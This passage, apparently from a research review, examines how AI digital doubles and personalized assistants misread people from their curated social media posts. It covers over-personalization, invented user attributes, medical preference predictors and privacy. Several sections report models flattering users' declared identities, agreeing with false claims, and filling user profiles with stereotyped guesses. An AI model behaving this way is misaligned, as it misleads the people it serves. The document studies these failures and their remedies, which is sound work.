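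A reply can also match a user's style but not their attitude. In one example, a post complained about a meeting that could have been an email. The real user had replied, "Story of my life." The trained model, writing as the same user, replied that the poster should be grateful to have a job. In Luxembourgish, training made the length of replies more realistic for all three models tested, but moved their meaning further from what people had written. These models all had about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might not have this problem.

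Even a perfect imitation would not show that a model knew what someone valued. A double could write flawless Instagram captions for the manager by learning how she presents her holidays, without learning that she would rather paint the kitchen. Her sister knows this but might write terrible captions. Neither SocialPersona nor tests of imitation can show whether the posts are misleading.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

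Researchers would need to compare posts with private evidence about the same people to find out how much of a double's error comes from the posts. Each participant would supply public posts, sent private messages, and an interview transcript. The researchers would take the same number of words from each source, say 3,000, and build a separate double from each with the same model and instructions. They would also build one double with no text, to measure the model's default answers, and one with another participant's text, to check that any improvement came from information about the participant.

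The doubles would then predict choices that the participants had not yet made. Over the next three months, participants might choose between real vouchers, decide how to spend a paid day off, and share records of what they bought. The predictions would be checked against these choices rather than a questionnaire. Offering some choices twice would show how predictable people were. If they were reasonably consistent, different results would point to different causes of the doubles' errors.

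| Posts | Private messages | Interview | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The model |
| Poor | Good | Good | The public audience |
| Poor | Poor | Good | People don't mention what matters unless someone asks |
| Good | Good | Good | Posts are good enough for these choices |

Samples with equal amounts of text could still cover different topics. Doubles built from posts might do badly because the posts are about holidays, rather than because people were performing for an audience. To separate these explanations, the researchers could pick random photographs from each participant's phone, including ones never posted, and ask the participant for captions that only the researchers would see. If doubles built from these captions did much better than doubles built from the real feed, the most likely reason would be the choice of what to post.

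Participants could describe their ideals beforehand, as they did for Back and colleagues. Errors towards those ideals would suggest that the posts were idealized, and errors towards the typical choice would suggest that the model gave default answers. Participants could also say afterwards which choices they were glad of, because people sometimes act against their values.

If each person made only one choice, the experiment would need roughly 700 to 1,400 people, depending on how similar the doubles' predictions were, to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3. Recording dozens of choices per person would reduce that number considerably.

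Studies have already tested parts of this design. A revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* compares doubles of the same participants built from different sources. On the General Social Survey, the scaled scores were 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for both, against 74% for demographics alone. The form of the evidence hardly mattered once a model had plenty of relevant private evidence. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that adding interview transcripts to demographics generally improved predictions of how consumers would respond to marketing. The AI-moderated interviews were richer than the fixed ones but had no clear advantage over them.

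Neither study included public posts or private messages. A cheap first step would be to repeat a study like Value Faces, whose participants uploaded their private chats, and also ask for their public posts.

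## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on the picture, and what reduces it

If the sales manager's digital double wrongly predicts that she would love Patagonia, an assistant with her credit card can act on that prediction and book the flights. Personalized assistants can go wrong in at least four ways when they use personal information: they personalize when nobody wants it, invent details, flatter the identity a person has declared, or decide for someone who can't answer. Curated posts could plausibly make all four worse. But most of the research used chat logs or invented users, and none of the studies below compared an assistant given a person's feed with one given private evidence about the same person.

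### Unwanted personalization

An assistant with a profile of its user tends to use it whether or not it helps. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits personalization into three steps. A model extracts facts about a user from old conversations, selects the ones relevant to a new request, and writes a reply that uses them. The researchers took real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had three annotators judge the results of each step.

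The five language models selected too many facts about the user. They picked 40–60% of the facts as relevant to a given request, while the annotators picked about 20%. Even for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most precise of the five, about 63% of the facts it picked were ones most annotators considered irrelevant. A smaller model selected "the user is creative" for a request for a basic definition, because the explanation could mention creative processes.

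For the last step, the models received only facts that most annotators had called relevant, so poor selection of facts can't explain the results. The annotators judged the personalized reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, including ties. On average, though, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with personalization. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers. A user might welcome a reference to her job that an annotator found pointless, or find it more intrusive than the annotator did.

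Whether people want a personalized answer also depends on the question. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, in *Personalization in Practice*, asked 1,200 people in the United States about 60 possible requests. About 66% wanted a personalized answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", but only 21% wanted one to a question about Python code. Another 800 people put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts and sent back the replies. On most topics covered by both studies, the chatbots seemed to personalize more than people wanted. However, the researchers measured personalization by how many recommendations fell outside the five most common answers, so a chatbot that answered at random would also have scored highly.

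The participants' own choices are better evidence. After looking at their stored memories, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would keep using the feature, but only 26% chose to keep personalization on at the end of the study. The researchers had asked everyone to switch it on for the study, so some people may have gone back to their usual settings.

Personalized advice can also leave out useful options, which is harder for a user to notice. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, pooled models' suggestions for each of 100 open questions into a list of about 20. They marked which suggestions would be useful to each of 50 people described in profiles. GPT-5.4's replies included 87% of the useful suggestions when it had no profile and 34% when it had one. Personalization is meant to narrow the options somewhat, since few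 people want twenty ideas, but an assistant using the manager's profile would tend to leave out suggestions that don't fit her feed, such as a month at home.

The same researchers tried a simple remedy, having the model check whether it needs the personal information before it answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 100 is the best possible score.

| What the score measures | No personal information | Profile and past chats | With the extra step |
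|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Including useful suggestions | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
| Not leaning towards the user's views | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

The extra step removed most of the irrelevant details but recovered less than a third of the missing suggestions. A model can delete "as a busy sales manager" from a reply without revising the advice itself.

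Training partly helps with selection. When Zhang, Liu and August trained a small model on the annotators' judgments, the share of its picks that the annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. But the share of relevant facts it missed also rose, from 6% to about a third.

The user is a better judge of relevance than the model or an annotator. An assistant could draft its answer with and without a fact about the user, and ask her about that fact only if the drafts differ in a way that matters. For example, it would help a manager with a spreadsheet without asking about her running, but it would ask whether to plan her leave around it.

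Models over-personalize even when they learn about a person from ordinary chats rather than curated posts. A feed might make this worse by supplying many facts about a few subjects. For example, an assistant that had seen three years of someone's beach photographs might mention the sea in answers to unrelated questions.

### Invented detail

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that she is a software engineer, that she went rock climbing last weekend, and that her cat knocked over her coffee. The model then infers that she lives in a modern minimalist flat, likes indie rock and is probably single. These details come from what the model associates with software engineers and climbers, or have no particular basis, even though they sound personal.

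Sun and colleagues built a test called MirageBench to measure how often this happens. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's home. Another model classified the resulting 143,616 claims as grounded in the facts, reasonable inferences from them, stereotypes, or fabrications. In 95% of the 400 cases compared, it agreed with a human annotator on whether a claim went too far.

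Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotypes or fabrications. The share also varied by task, from 27% for birthday presents to 58% for describing a home. Three facts about work and hobbies aren't enough to describe a stranger's home, so part of the failure is that the models attempted the task at all. Claims counted as unsupported even if they happened to be true of the invented person, so the figures measure how often models guess, not how often an assistant would be wrong about a real user.

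Guesses can also accumulate in an assistant's memory. In a small pilot with two invented users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The researchers had told the models to preserve earlier entries, which encouraged the accumulation, but that instruction doesn't explain why the model didn't correct its guess after the user's later remark.

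Models make similar mistakes with real conversations. Zhang, Liu and August used GPT-5.4 to classify why annotators were unsure about facts that a model had extracted. The most common reason was overgeneralization (54%), as when a model inferred that a user "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In another 16%, the model had treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as work experience in a cover letter for a fictional applicant.

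All of this happened without a curated feed, but one could plausibly make it worse. In MirageBench, 45% of claims went beyond the evidence when the invented person fitted a stereotype, compared with 37% when the person defied one. If people curate their feeds towards a recognizable type, such as the adventurous professional, a model may assume more confidently that they have the type's other traits. Researchers could test this by giving a model either a person's feed or a random sample of their unposted photographs, then counting the unsupported claims.

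Sun and colleagues propose that assistants label every stored attribute as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. The assistant would treat anything without a link as a hypothesis. They did not test the labels on a working assistant, but when they asked the same models to list inferences and cite evidence for them, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Listing inferences is easier than describing a flat, so labels would probably not lower error rates that far.

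Zhang, Liu and August tested a related check, in which a small model trained on human judgments flags poorly supported facts and sends them back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

Labels and checks like these can catch a claim that has no evidence behind it, but not one based on misleading evidence. If the manager captions a photograph "always chasing the next adventure", the profile records her love of adventure as something she stated. For posts, the label would also have to record the audience, because she wrote that caption for nine hundred followers but told her sister, "I'm exhausted, I just want to be at home".

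### When the profile is accurate but doesn't imply a preference

An assistant sometimes has to go beyond the stated facts. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the facts in a profile and the preference the assistant needs are about different things. In one task, a model reads conversations about someone's work and hobbies, infers their personality, and uses it to choose how to support them through a distressing event. In the other, it uses what someone does in their free time to judge whether their occupation suits their interests. Searching the profile for related text doesn't help, because talk about sport contains nothing about coping with grief. Standard methods of training models on personal data mostly taught them surface associations between words instead of the links between personality and preference.

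VIBE-Bench rewards models for applying links that psychologists have found across many people, which is uncomfortably close to what MirageBench counts as a stereotype. The difference depends on how the model uses the inference. It can reasonably suggest a coping strategy because it tends to suit people with a certain personality, but it shouldn't record that strategy as this user's preference. Because the users in VIBE-Bench are synthetic and the researchers built the correct answers from the same general links, the test can't show whether a real person would have liked the suggestion.

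The occupation task is close to the manager's situation. Her two promotions are real, and an assistant could correctly conclude from them that she is good at her job, but that wouldn't mean she wants to spend her leave on a management course in Lisbon.

### Flattering a declared identity

Language models often agree with users when they should disagree, which researchers call sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing about a user makes this worse. They wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to an invented person and containing a claim that a model should correct or at least push back on. They counted only inappropriate agreement.

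Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini, which suggests that developers can largely avoid the problem. The increase was also smaller, at 2.4 to 3.5 points, when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

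Wang, Wu and colleagues gave models factual questions along with profiles that stated a related preference, then scored how far the replies moved from a neutral answer towards that preference. When they reversed the stated preference, 94.8% of the replies reversed too. The researchers had chosen questions that a model could answer without knowing who was asking, unlike a question about where to go on holiday, where following the preference would be helpful.

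These results matter for a posted self because an assistant that reverses its answer when the profile is reversed will repeat whatever the profile contains. If the manager's profile says that she thrives on pressure, and she asks whether skipping holidays is bad for her health, she may get a more reassuring answer than her sister would to the same question. Some of the profiles in this study came from Reddit posts, but the researchers had no private evidence about the people who wrote them, so the results don't show whether the models were flattering those people as they are or as they present themselves online.

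Researchers disagree about why models flatter users. Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that models do so because they are trained for user satisfaction. People like hearing that they are right, so a model that learns from their approval learns to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested part of this argument in three collections of human judgments that developers use for training. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the gap was often largest where the user was right.

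That weakens the general version of the argument, but it doesn't show what would happen if an assistant learned from one person's approval over several years, which is closer to what Tolety and colleagues fear. Developers also use language models to grade replies during training, and those graders can reward agreement by accident. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write a grading guide for "social harmony", the guide included an instruction to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

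An assistant that flatters a public persona could also strengthen it. Suppose the manager posts about her ambition and gets many likes. Her assistant reads the posts and stores "career-driven". When she wonders whether she is too tired for the course in Lisbon, it tells her a challenge is just what she needs. She goes, posts about it, and gives the assistant more evidence for the profile. Research on likes and on identity shift supports some of these steps separately, but nobody has followed a group of users through the whole cycle. The manager could also notice at any point that she is exhausted and cancel.

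Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reducing flattery by withholding the profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for correction or disagreement. This is easy for arithmetic but harder for advice, because the assistant needs to know something about the person to advise them. Developers could also borrow the reversal test by having the assistant answer once with the user's profile and once with the opposite profile. If its view of the health risks changed, it would discard both answers and start again without a profile.

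### Deciding for someone who cannot answer

Unlike the manager, who can cancel a trip, some people can't correct an assistant at all. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted treatment to continue.

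Doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. When the best treatment is medically unclear, research suggests that relatives guess the patient's choice only slightly better than chance, and many find the responsibility very distressing. An earlier proposal would predict the choice from surveys of people of a similar age and background. Critics objected that a decision about one person should rest on her own values and reasons, which a survey of other people can't supply.

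Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. This material could include health records, answers to questionnaires about treatment, emails, blog posts, social media posts and purchases. Developers could give medical evidence more weight than, say, a shopping history by training on it more times. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

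The objection to using social media posts is that they may not be authentic evidence of what someone values. A woman might write "never give up" under a friend's cancer fundraiser to be kind, and a model could easily take it as a wish to be treated no matter what. Unlike the manager, who would eventually object to Patagonia, a patient who can't speak for herself can't explain that she only meant to be supportive.

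In the original proposal, Earp and colleagues wrote that developers should honour a person's request to exclude material, such as ten-year-old posts that no longer reflect her values. They also preferred medically relevant text where it exists. Critics tend to emphasise the online material more. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, for instance, describes P4s as models fine-tuned on a patient's "digital footprint".

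The right to exclude posts is a weak safeguard, because it depends on people planning ahead. Most people never write instructions for their own medical care. People who haven't done that are unlikely to have marked which of their old posts a model should ignore.

The group answered its critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists threats to authenticity from social media data among the ethical concerns about data. The group's general reply is that such concerns call for careful design and regulation, but don't show that nobody should build a P4. The group also cites an early prototype by other researchers, whose average accuracy of up to 70.6% matched or exceeded typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. That figure doesn't show whether social media posts would improve or distort the predictions.

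Researchers could test how training on people's posts affects a model's predictions by asking healthy people what they would want in particular medical situations, then comparing their answers with predictions from models trained with and without their posts. Earp and colleagues recommend testing personalized patient preference predictors (P4s) against healthy people's answers. These answers are imperfect, because people can misjudge how they would feel about a serious illness.

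Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators on the proposal, suggested the most promising remedy, which is to use the model earlier, while the person is still well. The model would draft treatment instructions, and the person would correct and approve them. The woman who wrote "never give up" could then delete the line about treatment no matter what. When her family needed the document, it would contain her own private decision, so the quality of the model's original guess would matter much less.

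### Keeping track of the audience

Each remedy so far deals with one failure. Others aim to improve the user model itself, and the simplest is to record who could see each post. If the record shows that the manager's head of department follows her, the assistant can treat the absence of complaints about work as missing information and give less weight to her enthusiasm about targets. Keeping this record requires almost no additional private data, because the platform already has the information.

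But knowing the audience doesn't show how much the manager left out because of it, just as the diner's feed didn't show how often she ate at home. Recording the audience should make an assistant less confident. That is useful if the assistant then asks a question or looks for other evidence, but frustrating if it just hedges.

A further step is to build a separate profile for each relationship, as in Value Faces. These profiles help with a message to the manager's sister but not with planning a month off, and the system has to read private messages to build them.

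### Letting people inspect the profile

Users can correct a profile only if they see it. In *Personalization in Practice*, 55% of the ChatGPT users with stored memories hadn't known the feature existed. After reading their memories, 23% of users wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. One participant reported that nothing stored about them was true, including the name.

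*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) studied what happens when people examine an AI's picture of their values in detail. Twenty people in their twenties exchanged messages with a chatbot called Day, most of them over several weeks. In a two-hour interview, each then saw a map of the topics that a model had extracted from the conversations, with the supporting messages. They also judged the model's attempts to answer as they would when asked difficult questions, such as how to balance community against individual freedom. Finally, they compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. One came from their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and the other from the model's answers on their behalf.

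The model's charts matched the questionnaires moderately well but tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Fifteen of the 20 participants preferred the chart from their own answers, and the other five chose the model's. Even so, 13 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, including at least eight who had preferred the chart from their own answers.

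People can be impressed by an AI's account of them without finding it the most accurate one available. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which an assistant misleads someone by appearing to understand them. A more ordinary risk is that a user skims a well-written profile, feels understood and approves it.

Letting people inspect their profiles should work best against invented details, because people know, for example, whether they are learning French. It will probably work less well against idealization. The manager might read "adventurous, ambitious, always on the move", recognize the person she likes to be, and leave the entry alone. Showing the evidence behind each entry could help, because "Adventurous: 41 holiday posts, no private messages or searches" would give her more reason to hesitate than the adjective alone.

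### Asking directly

An assistant can avoid much of this inference by asking what the user wants. In the experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz, asking helped the chatbot judge people's personalities, and a question about the task itself is easier still. "Do you want to travel in your month off or stay at home?" takes the manager a few seconds to answer and doesn't require the assistant to know anything about her personality.

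OpenAI's guidance for its own models also puts instructions first. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company says its models should serve people's values, within limits it sets and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the best indication of what those values are. By that standard, if the manager asks for a quiet month, her request should outweigh three years of beach photographs, because she wrote the captions for her followers and not as instructions to the assistant.

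The word "ordinarily" matters because instructions can conflict. The teacher who wants to read more might ask his assistant not to lift the limit on his video app after eleven, then tell it to do so at midnight. Both instructions are clear, but an assistant that always obeyed the latest one would be useless to him as a safeguard, and refusing outright would mean treating its judgment of what he wants as better than his own. He could prevent the conflict by saying in advance how the assistant should handle such a request, for example by making him wait ten minutes.

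People may also present themselves favourably to an assistant, or not know what they want. They tire of questions too, so an assistant should ask only about choices that are expensive, hard to reverse, or depend on a fact it is unsure about, such as booking flights to Patagonia.

### Inferring motives from wider activity

When people can't easily say what they need, an assistant could look for patterns in what they do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this in layers. It starts with plain observations, for example that a user called Amy asked for a more theoretical rewrite of her paper and then rejected it as too pretentious. A language model groups observations that repeat or contradict one another and suggests a motive for each group. It then groups those suggested motives in the same way, across days or conversations. One observation can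 support several motives, so taking on extra work might contribute to both "overcommits" and "puts off difficult tasks".

In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for an existing method. Zhao and colleagues report that the added depth didn't sacrifice accuracy, but its average accuracy rating was somewhat lower than the existing method's, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Some loss would not be surprising, because it is harder to be right about why someone does something than about what they did.

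The researchers then recorded the computer use of 12 people for at least four days and had an assistant propose actions based on its conclusions. Participants rated the proposals across 35 tasks. Those guided by inferred motives addressed people's underlying needs significantly better than the others did, and were about as useful in the short term.

These results are promising for the manager's problem. A system that saw her compare paint prices, abandon three flight searches and look up insomnia might conclude that she needs rest, which nothing in her feed suggests. But the trial was small and short, and it didn't compare computer activity with public posts. The system could also build an elaborate false story from such records. If she had looked up insomnia for her mother, it might still conclude that she needs rest herself.

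### The privacy cost

Most of these remedies replace public evidence with private data, which people have good reasons to protect. The ChatGPT memories that participants shared in *Personalization in Practice* included health histories, illegal drug use, and details about friends and their children. A system that records a screen for four days could capture all of that, along with passwords and bank balances. If someone stole the data, or a company later changed how it used them, the manager would lose far more than she could from a misjudged holiday plan.

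Other people's privacy is also at risk. A user's messages may include her sister's words and their mother's medical news, though neither woman agreed to let an assistant read them. This is already a practical concern, since Meta's Muse keeps a page for each person in a user's life. Replacing names with generic labels, as Value Faces does, offers some protection, but anyone who knows the user can easily identify "the user's sister."

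A user's consent is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the exchange is a good one. *Personalization in Practice* invited participants to share their ChatGPT memories and offered half of them an extra 40 cents. Among people who had any memories, 21% shared them without the payment and 44% with it. Some may have had nothing sensitive to hide. Still, if 40 cents can double the number of people who share their memories, a button labelled "Improve my experience" could probably persuade many people too.

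Developers can reduce the loss of privacy by having the assistant read only as much as the decision warrants. An assistant could process private records on the user's own device, keep the conclusion and delete the source, although a stored conclusion such as "has trouble sleeping" can itself be sensitive. It could also ask for a specific record, such as last year's leave dates, instead of the whole inbox. A person preparing instructions for their own medical care may reasonably decide that years of emails are worth including. To plan the manager's month off, the assistant can ask her what she wants to do with it, without reading her messages to her sister.
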